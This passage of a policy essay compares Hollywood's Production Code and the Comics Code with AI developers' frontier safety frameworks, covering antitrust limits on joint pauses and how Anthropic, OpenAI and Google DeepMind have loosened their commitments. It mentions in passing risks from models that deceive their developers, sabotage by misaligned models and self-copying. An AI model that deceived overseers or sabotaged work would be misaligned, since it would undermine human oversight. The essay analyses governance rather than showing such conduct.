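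Joint standards can also hold safety back. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. An AI standards body could have the same effect if its members agreed not to exceed its standard.

### Agreeing to slow down

An agreement between developers to delay training or release would carry much more legal risk than a shared test, because it would directly restrict output and innovation. If the companies argued that they were preventing a catastrophe, the 1978 ruling against the engineers, who had also appealed to public safety, would count against that defense.

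The companies could argue that a short, narrow agreement, such as one to hold back a model until software makers had fixed the flaws it had found, looks less like a cartel than an open-ended pause does. They could add that they would lose sales during the delay, which the FTC treated as a sign of good faith in the case of children. But a joint pause would also save them a good deal of spending on computing power and protect whichever company was ahead when it began, so a judge could reasonably suspect mixed motives.

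Pitofsky suggested that nervous entertainment companies submit a specific plan to the FTC and ask for an advisory opinion, as the direct marketing industry had done. The Justice Department offers similar opinions. AI companies could submit a plan stating who would delay what, for how long, and who would decide when the delay ended. A favourable opinion would make a federal suit unlikely, but it would not bind state attorneys general or customers seeking damages.

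Companies also cannot count on every administration to view a voluntary restraint the same way. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. The department closed the case a few months later without taking action.

Companies that want everyone to slow down would be safer asking for a law. Competitors may lobby together even for rules they could not lawfully agree on among themselves, and the broadcasters' 1982 settlement expressly preserved that right. A waiting period between models, like the one Amodei proposed in November, would raise no antitrust problem if Congress imposed it.

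Congress could instead pass a narrow exemption for joint safety measures, like the one it passed in 1990 for television violence. Pitofsky warned that it is hard to write an exemption that covers exactly what legislators intend. Developers allowed to discuss when to release a model could easily start discussing what to charge for it. Experience with television violence also suggests an exemption will do little if the companies don't much want to cooperate.

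### A FINRA for AI

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a way round the dilemma. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers under a statute. Every brokerage firm must join. FINRA writes rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, can approve or reject. It can fine members, suspend them or bar them from the business, and they can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget.

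In Thomas's version, Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above a certain size to join a self-regulatory organisation under it. The Frontier Model Forum, to which most leading developers already belong, would take on that role. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further safety tests before release. A company that released the model without running them would face fines and the suspension of the model. Small changes, such as a new version of a test, could take effect at once, but the agency could reverse them.

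The rules would carry penalties, and because Congress had authorised the arrangement, companies could enforce them together without fear of antitrust suits. A more careful developer would also no longer lose business to a less careful one, since both would have to meet the same standard.

The main objection is capture. Thomas concedes the danger and proposes independent directors, public comment and protection for whistleblowers. A case from finance shows why such safeguards would be needed. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. FINRA's predecessor had not stopped them. Thomas argues that an agency could watch a dozen AI developers more easily than the SEC can watch more than 3,000 brokers. That is probably true, but suspending a model that millions of people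 use at work would be a far harder decision than shutting down a small brokerage, especially for a board that included the developer and its rivals.

He is less worried that big companies would use the rules to keep out new ones, since anyone building a frontier model already spends billions and can afford to comply. That answers the complaint about cost, but it doesn't help a company whose business depends on publishing its model weights if the other members vote to forbid releasing them.

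The Constitution limits how much power a private body can have. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a brokerage before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private organisation probably cannot lawfully exercise that power on its own. Thomas would give the new agency the final say over both rules and penalties. But if a model were already helping people to attack hospitals, a months-long review would come too late, so the agency would need officials who could approve a suspension within hours.

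## Why the film and comics codes were abandoned

The broadcasters dropped their television code soon after a court ruled against one of its advertising rules. The film studios replaced their code with ratings, and the comics publishers left theirs one by one, though no court ordered either group to abandon its code.

There are four common explanations for why the film and comics codes were abandoned. The threat of government action may have faded, so the codes no longer protected anyone. The gatekeepers may have lost the power to keep unapproved products from the public. Outsiders may have shown that breaking the rules was profitable. Or audiences may have stopped objecting to what the codes banned.

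Dates help test the first three explanations. If a code ended because the legal threat faded, companies should have left soon after the law became harmless and had little reason to replace the code. If gatekeepers mattered most, open defiance should have started where distribution had changed. If outsiders' profits were the cause, members should have followed the outsiders fairly quickly. A change in taste is harder to date, because *The Outlaw* drew large crowds in the 1940s, when the film Code was at its strongest.

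### Film after the studios lost their theatres

In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* that the big film companies had conspired to fix ticket prices and had favoured large theatre circuits over small independent ones. The five companies that owned theatres had to give them up, and most had done so by the summer of 1953. The ruling broke up the arrangement that enforced the Code's moral rules, although the case did not concern those rules.

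The law was changing too. In *Paramount*, the Court remarked in passing that the First Amendment protected films as part of the press. It made this its holding in *Burstyn v. Wilson* in 1952, after New York had withdrawn the licence of an Italian film, *The Miracle*, as sacrilegious. The Court called censorship before release a kind of infringement "to be especially condemned". State censorship declined gradually, and by 1972 only one state board was left, according to Jacobs.

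Television gave families free entertainment at home, and from 1952 it had its own code. Cinemas therefore had more to gain from films that television would not show. Piepenburg adds that cinemas faced competition from racier foreign films.

By 1953 there was some evidence for all four explanations. That year the director Otto Preminger filmed *The Moon Is Blue*, a stage comedy about a young woman who talks openly about sex but won't have it before marriage. TCM's *The Moon Is Blue* reports that Joseph Breen, who ran the Code's office, objected mainly to its tone, because it treated seduction as a joke, though later accounts often claim that the office rejected it over words such as "virgin". Preminger refused to change it. His distributor, United Artists, removed the clause in his contract that required a seal and released the film without one.

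Some theatre chains cancelled their bookings, and others took the film hoping the controversy would sell tickets. By January it had played in almost 3,500 theatres in the United States and Canada, according to Harrison's Reports (1954), a trade paper. In an advertisement in Motion Picture Daily (1953), the distributor claimed ticket sales of more than $8.5 million in 21 weeks. TCM gives a domestic figure of $4 million, which is probably the distributor's share of ticket sales. Even that was about ten times the film's production cost, excluding pay that Preminger and others had deferred.

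According to the advertisement, the film also earned 81% more than the western *High Noon* in the same 68 cities. The distributor presumably chose cities that made the film look good, but it was almost certainly a hit.

Harrison's Reports pointed out that the seal no longer bound the important theatres once the studios had given them up. It still supported the Code but thought it needed modernising. It argued that producers had to make every film suit everyone when theatres had to take a studio's whole output, but that this was no longer necessary.

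State censorship was still a threat when United Artists released the film, which Kansas, Maryland and Ohio banned. A Maryland judge overturned the ban there in December 1953, remarking that "if the Production Code were law it would be plainly unconstitutional". The Supreme Court ruled against Kansas almost two years later. *Burstyn* probably made United Artists more confident of winning such cases, but in states without censors the film reached screens because theatre owners were free to book it.

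The film's success certainly owed something to public taste. When censors in Birmingham, Alabama, tried to cut the film and keep out anyone under 21, members of local women's clubs objected, saying it taught teenagers a good moral lesson. But some of the film's appeal came from being banned. People in Boston and Memphis, which also banned it, drove to theatres outside town to see what the fuss was about. A producer who broke the Code after everyone else had done so could not expect the same free publicity.

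### From one exception to a new system

Preminger did it again in 1955 with *The Man with the Golden Arm*, in which Frank Sinatra plays a drug addict. Breen had called the story unacceptable several years earlier, when another company wanted to film it. United Artists had put $1 million into the film and released it without a seal, despite the risk of a $25,000 fine from the studios' association. It took about $4.3 million in the United States, and Sinatra received an Oscar nomination. (TCM dates the distributor's departure from the association to 1953, but the association could hardly have fined a company that had already left.)

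Outsiders' profits were not enough to end the Code, since most of the other studios kept submitting films for more than a decade after the mid-1950s. The Catholic Legion of Decency still condemned films, which could lose a studio many Catholic customers, and a seal still gave some protection against local censors. The Code's office also became easier to satisfy, and in 1961 it gave seals to both of the Preminger films it had earlier refused.

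*The Pawnbroker*, about a Holocaust survivor in New York, reached American theatres in 1965. The Production Code office refused it a seal because two scenes showed women's bare breasts, one of them in a concentration camp. The producer found a distributor willing to release it anyway, and New York's censors passed it without the cuts the office wanted. The Motion Picture Association of America then voted 6–3 to grant the film an exception as a "special and unique case" if the producer shortened the scenes, and he made only minimal cuts. The film was going to reach the public with or without a seal, so refusing one would mainly have shown how little the seal mattered.

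The Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* the same year made state censorship much harder by requiring censors to prove, and prove quickly, that a film was unlawful. If companies had kept the Code only because they feared censors, they could have scrapped it then without replacing it.

But a different legal threat was growing. Cities that could no longer easily ban films for adults began to set up boards to decide which ones were suitable for children. In spring 1968 the Supreme Court struck down Dallas's ordinance because its standards were too vague, but it did not object to age classification itself. Jack Valenti, president of the studios' association since 1966, believed that as many as forty local boards were ready to start classifying films. Senator Margaret Chase Smith was pushing for a national system.

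Valenti introduced the industry's own age ratings on 1 November 1968, with the approval of the theatre owners and film importers. He said the industry would no longer "approve or disapprove" of a film's content.

Valenti later gave several reasons for the change: weaker studios, more independent film-makers, a changing culture and the possibility of government intervention. Piepenburg suspects that fear of government was the main one, and the dates support her on why ratings arrived in 1968 rather than a few years later. One kind of government control had become much less likely by then, but another had become more likely, and ratings were a better answer to the new one. The dates therefore don't support the idea that the Code ended because the threat had gone. The loss of the theatres better explains why the old Code was already failing by 1968.

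### Comics and the shops that did not need a seal

Nyberg found from the files of the comics publishers' association that it had drafted the main changes to the Comics Code before Marvel published three Spider-Man issues about drug abuse without the seal in 1971. Marvel's Stan Lee liked to say that the issues led the association to change its rules. Marvel had asked for permission, and although the association refused, the request led it to review the whole code. It drafted the main changes in December 1970, and they took effect on 1 February 1971. The Spider-Man issues carried cover dates from May to July.

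The members held a special meeting on 1 February to reprimand Marvel, whose representative promised to use the seal on everything after the three issues of the Spider-Man story. The revised code allowed horror comics again but still banned the words "horror" and "terror" from their titles. Of the revisions, only the section on drugs came after the Spider-Man story.

The publisher defied the code's administrators but wanted to remain a member. The episode also counts against the idea that the code depended on a threat from Washington. The federal health department had asked Lee for a story about drugs, and in 1971 the administrators would not approve it, yet the code lasted another forty years.

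The larger change was in distribution. Wholesalers who supplied newsstands kept asking for the seal, but in the 1970s specialist distributors began selling directly to comics shops, which did not require it. Deverell's *This isn’t a mudhole… It’s an operating table* cites an estimate that the number of shops grew from about 200 in 1977 to 500 in 1987. These shops let new publishers reach readers without joining the association. One such publisher, Mirage, produced *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, which grew into a large franchise.

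In 1984 the code's office rejected an issue of DC's horror comic *The Saga of the Swamp Thing*, then written by Alan Moore. DC published it without the seal and soon stopped submitting the series. A DC editor later claimed that orders from comics shops had risen by 50% in six months. The editor was promoting DC's own comic, and Moore's growing reputation may have mattered more than the missing seal, but dropping the seal clearly did not ruin the series. Two years later DC published *Watchmen* and *The Dark Knight Returns*, which were also aimed at comics shops and had no seal.

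DC kept the seal on its newsstand comics during the same years. This is some of the best evidence that gatekeepers mattered, because one company, under the same laws, followed the code only where distributors asked for a seal. The comparison is imperfect because comics shops also attracted older readers.

A fading threat of censorship does not explain well why publishers moved away from the comics code in the 1980s. In 1985 the Senate held hearings on rock lyrics, and comics shops worried about local obscenity laws. Deverell describes the code in this period as a "paper shield". Publishers could point to their approved comics if anyone attacked the industry, while publishing bolder ones for the shops. The association accepted this in 1989, when a new version of the code let members publish comics without the seal as long as they kept them off newsstands and warned distributors and shops about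 adult content.

The seal lost value as newsstand sales shrank. Marvel left in 2001, after the code's office had demanded changes to an issue of *X-Force*, and set up its own ratings. DC stayed for almost another decade, so even the exit of a leading publisher did not prompt others to leave quickly. DC left in January 2011 and also introduced its own ratings. Archie announced its departure a day later. In 2010, Archie had already been printing the seal without sending its comics to the association for review.

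In both industries, the dates fit the loss of gatekeepers better than a fading threat of law, and they do not show that the fading threat ended either code by itself. The loss of gatekeepers made it possible for producers to defy the rules, but they would have had little reason to do so if nobody had wanted to see or read the results.

### Why companies stayed with ratings

The film Code set one standard for every film. Since children could walk into any theatre, a film for adults had to suit children too. The comics code likewise approved only what was fit for the youngest readers. Nakkab points out that audiences under the Code could not see a film that broke the rules because nobody would have made it (Hughes and Preminger were exceptions), whereas ratings leave the choice to the viewer. Ratings are graded, so a film unsuitable for a ten-year-old can still get an official label and play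 in ordinary theatres.

Suppose a film for adults would earn $6 million if every theatre showed it uncut to anyone who bought a ticket. It would earn $4 million if the producer cut it to meet the code's single standard. Released uncut without a seal, it would lose some theatres but still earn $4.5 million, so the producer would do better outside the code.

Now the industry replaces the code with ratings. The uncut film gets an R, loses some teenage customers and earns $5.5 million. Without a rating it would still earn $4.5 million, because some theatres refuse unrated films. The theatres are no more powerful than before, but the producer now does better inside the system because following the rules costs him only $0.5 million instead of $2 million.

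Theatres that would no longer insist on a seal were willing to insist on a rating. According to a 1981 source that Piepenburg cites, about 85% of theatres belonged to an association whose members did not show unrated films. One reason is that almost any producer can get a rating, so a theatre owner who refuses unrated films gives up far fewer films that adults want to see than one who refuses films without a seal.

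The new gatekeepers in comics wanted labels too. In 1986 Diamond, a large distributor to comics shops, told publishers to at least identify the contents of their comics when shops placed orders. A shop in Texas made children get a parent's approval to buy the more mature titles. DC responded to such worries by marking some comics "suggested for mature readers".

Producers also began to bargain for the rating they wanted instead of fighting the system. Many thought a G rating, for general audiences, would keep teenagers away, so the makers of *Popeye* (1980) added a swear word to avoid a G.

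The strictest ratings worked less well. The association had not registered X as a trademark, so pornographers used it freely, and film-makers with serious films for adults began to avoid it. George Romero released his horror film *Dawn of the Dead* without a rating. The association replaced X with NC-17 in 1990. A strictest rating that keeps a product out of most outlets, as an adults-only rating does for console games, amounts to a ban, and gives producers the same reason to leave the system that they had under the old codes.

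### Are capability thresholds bans or grades?

As written, the thresholds in frontier safety frameworks resemble ratings, since a developer can sell even a model at the top level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after declaring it Critical for cybersecurity. The 1934 film Code had no equivalent level that allowed a studio to release a film about adultery to adults only.

However, an R rating loses a producer some customers without requiring him to alter the film, whereas a developer whose model crosses a threshold may have to change the model, pay for other safeguards and delay its release. If nobody knows how to make adequate safeguards, the threshold is effectively a ban until somebody does. Developers also can't label a dangerous model and leave the choice to the buyer, because the buyer may intend to do harm.

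A threshold is therefore best seen as a ban with conditions. The more those conditions cost a company, the more the threshold will feel like a ban rather than a grade. Filters that rarely trouble honest customers may cost little more than a rating. An open-ended delay while rivals sell their best models would give the company the same reason to defect that Preminger had.

How a developer distributes its models also matters. OpenAI could let a small group of testers use Astra's strongest cyber abilities and give everyone else a more restricted version, much as a cinema admits only adults to some films. A developer that publishes its weights can't restrict access this way. This makes no difference below the threshold, but above it, the rule that allows a closed developer a limited release may forbid an open-weight developer to publish at all. Open-weight developers therefore have the strongest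 commercial reason to stay outside the frameworks or to set their thresholds very high.

### What could end the AI frameworks

The closest equivalent to *Burstyn* would be a court ruling that struck down laws such as California's SB 53, or an act of Congress that overrode state laws without replacing them. Developers might then weaken their frameworks, but they would not necessarily drop them at once, since the film Code outlived *Burstyn* by 16 years. A new legal threat could have as much effect as the loss of an old one. If Congress seemed likely to license frontier models, for example, the companies might replace their separate frameworks with a shared standard, as the studios replaced the Code with ratings.

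AI has no obvious equivalent of *Paramount*, because no gatekeeper has yet made developers' sales depend on following their own safety frameworks. In that respect, AI developers are already about as free as film producers were after 1953. If cloud providers began requiring compliance, large developers could reduce the providers' leverage by building more data centres of their own.

A competitor that profits without a framework is a more immediate danger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had not published a frontier safety framework, released the weights of its R1 model. Its free app soon topped the download chart in Apple's American app store. The leading American developers kept their frameworks, and several companies published new ones that year. But this was an easy test because the American companies had not yet declared any model past the thresholds that required their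 strongest safeguards, so having a framework was little burden.

OpenAI would find it much harder to keep holding back its own model if an outsider published one as good at hacking as Astra. Its framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's promise to delay could likewise stop applying if a close rival lacked strong safety measures. The AI companies wrote these exceptions in advance, whereas the film association had to vote on one for *The Pawnbroker*.

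AI companies have a better argument than the film studios had for relaxing their rules when outsiders don't follow them. If criminals can already download a dangerous model, a company prevents less harm by making its own model refuse to help them. But this argument covers only some risks. An outsider's model doesn't make it any safer for OpenAI's own agents to break into other companies' systems, and a second model may still be dangerous if it is more capable or easier to use than the first.

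A change of taste would mean that customers, staff and officials had grown used to powerful AI models. They might reasonably worry less after several models had crossed a threshold without a disaster. Changing public attitudes were a good reason to change the film rules, which were largely about what people found acceptable, but the risk of a biological attack doesn't fall just because people are bored with warnings about it. A developer that wants to drop a threshold should be able to show that the ability is less dangerous than it thought, or that defences have improved, and outsiders could check that evidence.

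## How rules weaken while the institution survives

A developer that finds a capability threshold inconvenient can weaken it without dropping it, by redefining the dangerous ability, adding an exception or turning a promise into a goal. The framework will stay on its website. Film ratings are an older case of a system that has outlasted its early standards. The ratings office that replaced the Production Code in 1968 is still running, so studios and theatres must find it useful, but a parent can't tell from its survival whether a film rated PG-13 today would have got the same rating thirty years ago.

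Drift is the gradual weakening of a rule while the body behind it survives, but some loosening is justified. Suppose a town bans lorries over ten tonnes from a bridge. Raising the limit to twelve tonnes is justified if engineers test the bridge and find it stronger than they had thought. If the town raises the limit because the local brewery has bought twelve-tonne lorries, the rule has drifted, since the town has no new evidence that the bridge can bear the extra weight.

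To tell a justified revision from a weakening, it helps to ask whether the rule changed because of new evidence or because it had begun to stop people doing what they wanted. Sometimes both are true. People rarely test a limit until someone wants to exceed it, and that person may even pay for the test. Suspicious timing is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong.

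### More violence under the same label

The PG-13 rating, introduced in 1984, warns parents that a film may not suit children under 13 but lets anyone buy a ticket. An R rating keeps out unaccompanied under-17s. Piepenburg reported in 2018 that PG-13 films had taken nearly half of box-office revenue since 1995, so a studio with a violent film has good reason to want a PG-13.

Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota tested whether film rating standards had loosened in *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* (2004). They compared the ratings of 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003 with content scores from two review services for parents, Kids-in-Mind and Screen It. Among films with the same rating, the amount of violence, sex and swearing rose over the period. Thompson said PG-13 films were approaching what R-rated films looked like in 1992.

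The result depends on the reviewers having kept the same standards for eleven years. The real increase was larger than the measured one if they grew more tolerant, as many viewers did, and smaller if they became better at spotting things to object to.

Brad Bushman, Patrick Jamieson and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (2013) by counting violent scenes. They took 15 of the 30 best-selling films of each year from 1950 to 2012, 945 in all, and had coders record the violence in each and, for films from 1985 onwards, whether it involved guns. Gun violence in PG-13 films more than tripled between 1985 and 2012. When the rating was new, these films had about as much gun violence as films rated G or PG. By 2012 they had more than R-rated films did.

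A count doesn't measure how graphic the violence is. A PG-13 superhero film may have dozens of bloodless shootings, while an R-rated thriller has one that is hard to watch. The ratings office could therefore have applied the same rule about gore throughout while allowing more shootings. Even then, a parent who assumed that PG-13 meant little gun violence would have been wrong.

The film industry usually replies that parents' standards changed too. Raters are supposed to judge a film as today's parents would, so the labels should change when parents' standards do. This is a good reply about swearing, where labels mainly serve to warn parents about things they dislike. It is weaker for violence if watching it harms children whether or not their parents mind.

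Parents' standards can also shift for poor reasons. In *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (2014), Daniel Romer and colleagues showed 1,000 parents short violent or sexual scenes and asked how old a child should be to see each film. The parents' answers fell from about 17 at the start to about 14 by the end. Raters watch films for a living, so they may well become desensitised faster than the parents they represent. The association could check by asking raters each year to judge a few forgotten films from the 1990s and publishing the results.

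### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training and release if a model was about to reach the next level of danger before the safeguards for that level were ready. According to GovAI, the original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

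This exception was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this commitment to be binding, and GovAI says Anthropic failed to correct them.

The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
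|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards are not ready | A promise, with an exception for unprotected rivals | A promise to delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its serious rivals have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
| Stopping states from stealing model weights | An expected requirement at a later level | A recommendation to the whole industry, with research projects as a company goal |
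| A written safety case once a model can do an entry-level researcher's work | A promise | No longer a commitment |
| Safeguards for future models | Plans for two levels ahead | Plans for one level ahead |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | A promise | A promise, whatever rivals do |
| Regular reports on overall risk | No requirement | Every three to six months |

The old exception had already made Anthropic's promise to pause conditional, but the rewrite also lowered the default safeguards for future dangers. Previously, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals did not keep up. Now it has to strengthen the weaker ones only if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

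The new wording matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing. The duty to delay applies only when the company has "clear evidence" of its lead or "strong evidence" about its competitors' safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to judge either. That uncertainty now leaves the company free to continue, whereas the old wording would have kept its promise to pause in force.

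Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that pausing on its own could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also argued that the old policy had given it a motive to deny crossing a threshold, because an admission could trigger a pause or very expensive safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the strictest security standard, which would protect a model from the most capable states, was not yet possible.

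Karnofsky's point about security is new evidence in a sense, because Anthropic had learned how hard the work was by building its existing protections. But none of these reasons is evidence that an unprotected model is less dangerous than Anthropic thought in 2023. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic weakened the promise before it became a constraint, because the company expected it to become one. The change therefore counts as drift, even though Anthropic announced it openly and gave serious arguments for it.

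### Smaller revisions

Some of Anthropic's smaller changes are harder to classify. In 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. This was much more time than the three-day delay called for, but the company had also found that frequent deadlines pushed its teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them.

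On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company applied the standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft. This is plausible, but one employee who leaked the weights could also put an unguarded model into many people's hands. Given the timing, it is fair to suspect that Anthropic narrowed the standard partly because it would soon have to comply with it.

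Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has changed it four times since. Until February 2026, a model reached the lower of two research thresholds if it could fully do the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. On 10 February the company admitted that it was finding this hard to rule out, and two weeks later it dropped that threshold. The rule would mainly have required a written case about the risk of misaligned models, and Anthropic had just published a report on that subject, so dropping the threshold probably spared the company little, even though it looks like an escape from a rule that was about to apply.

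The July 2026 revision concerned the remaining research threshold. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors cancelled out the gain, because progress might then continue at the same rate. This removed one way of crossing the threshold a few months before the company declared that it had been met. But a company that only wanted to avoid that declaration would be unlikely to have let an expected doubling of the pace count, and Anthropic relied on such a doubling when it made the declaration in November.

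Other revisions made the policy stronger. The risk reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. GovAI knows of no other developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic also added sabotage by misaligned models to its list of dangers, and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

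Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with public progress reports. By April it had met two of them, including the launch of ambitious security research projects. The company says it will try not to make a goal easier "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. This is close to a rule against gradual weakening, but it covers only the roadmap's goals, not the commitments in the policy.

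### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI adopted an exception that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so. It must also announce that it is relaxing its safeguards, judge that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

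These are real conditions, and the public announcement is especially useful because it prevents the company from quietly lowering its standard. The condition about overall risk is less reassuring. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack each year, and OpenAI calculates that relaxing its own safeguards would add a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI might reasonably call that increase small. But if ten developers each relaxed their safeguards on the same reasoning, the chance would double to 2%.

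The requirement to stay ahead of the rival doesn't solve this. If the rival's filters stopped 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI's could drop from stopping 95% to 30% and still be stronger. The minimum safeguards then depend on the least careful developer with a dangerous model, rather than on what the danger requires.

The same update removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks under the framework and left it to other policies. The update also introduced reports on how well safeguards work, alongside those on what models can do.

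Google DeepMind linked its safeguards to those of other companies two months before OpenAI did. In its first framework, in May 2024, it said it would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise testing, if a model approached a dangerous level of capability before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it recast its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that its adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

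Google DeepMind's later revisions mostly added to its framework. The February 2025 version included an approach to models that deceive their developers. In September 2025, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, roughly the subject OpenAI had dropped, and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

All three developers had included provisions about rivals' behaviour in their frameworks by April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's much-criticised rewrite. They may have copied one another, or reached the same wording because they faced the same competitive pressure.

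### Two outside assessments

The December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues, which scored the twelve companies' frameworks, also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. Several companies measured their risks relative to competitors', and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry.

Vague wording makes it hard to see when a company weakens its rules. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company that promises only to keep risk "acceptable" can start accepting ten times as much risk without changing the text. Outsiders would notice that change if the company had set a limit of a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year and then raised it to one in a hundred thousand.

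The assessment also shows that the companies could do more to guard against drift. The median score on governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions, was 20%. A company that copied its peers' best practices would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a story carried by NPR stations on 7 July 2026, reported that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The study was almost certainly the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules on AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the same finding from the index that day.

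Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

The grades are a poor guide to drift because each combines many things. Anthropic dropped its broad promise to pause between the previous edition, from winter 2025, and this one, but its overall grade did not change. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C.

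Comparing individual promises provides better evidence. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, said that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if its competitors did the same, that OpenAI had attached similar conditions, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely". The index also found that all four companies had once banned military uses of their AI and had since reversed that position.

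Nong is right about the direction, but a little harsh on Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has a clear lead, and has stated in its policy since April 2026 that it remains free to pause at any time. Google DeepMind's original promise allowed alternatives to stopping. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Krishan that the companies have "all broken promises now". Some changed their promises before they had to act on them, which is different from breaking them, though the difference may not matter much to people who relied on the original wording.

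### How flexible should a framework be?

The best argument for flexible frameworks is that companies wrote the first ones before they knew much about the dangers or how to test for them. In 2023 Anthropic planned stronger safeguards for models that showed an early ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later it concluded that reaching the threshold it had set for this ability did not justify those safeguards. Keeping the rule would have used effort that could have gone into more serious risks.

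GovAI also defends the 2026 rewrite as the best of three options, because it prefers an honest weak promise to a strong one that the company will not keep. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which in its view would have ended its chance to do safety research on leading models. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. The third option was to publish more about the risks and admit that it was unlikely to pause alone.

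But a promise to pause can be useful even if a company might break it. Breaking it would draw attention from the public and perhaps regulators, so managers have a reason to prepare safeguards early. GovAI thinks a company would not face the same reaction if it admitted to unacceptable risk in a risk report but justified release anyway. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding comparable reports.

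Promises can also motivate work inside a company. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's account of the rewrite, one of the original goals was to make developers work urgently on safeguards by forbidding them to train certain models until those safeguards were in place. Anthropic counts this as a success of its earlier policy. Public goals may have some of the same effect, but a team that misses one only embarrasses the company. Under the old requirement, the same failure could have delayed a model.

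Companies need much more freedom to change their methods than to change how much risk they will accept. If a better test for biological risk appears, Anthropic should be able to adopt it the same week. But a new exception for competitors, or a weaker security standard for the next model, can expose the public to more risk even if every test stays the same. Anthropic's rules for changing its policy treat both kinds of change alike.

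### Making drift harder

Advance notice would help by letting outsiders object to a revision beforehand, since Anthropic can publish one on the day it takes effect. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days of making them, which helps people identify drift but is too late to prevent it.

The California rule may not apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that most people read. Anthropic calls that policy voluntary and covers its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. The company could therefore weaken the policy without changing the legally binding framework, so outsiders have to track both.

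A stricter rule would make a company publish any weakening of its safeguards 60 days before it took effect and apply the old version to models already in training. The company could still relax its standards for future models, but it could not relax one a week before a finished model had to meet it. Changes that tightened safeguards could take effect at once.

Requiring outside approval for changes would go further. Giving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over changes, instead of only a right to be consulted, would be a modest step because the trust is part of the company's own governance. An independent auditor would be further removed from the company. On 6 December 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the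 month and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A company could give its auditor the power to approve or reject any weakening of its framework, but an auditor hired to monitor safety doesn't automatically have that power.

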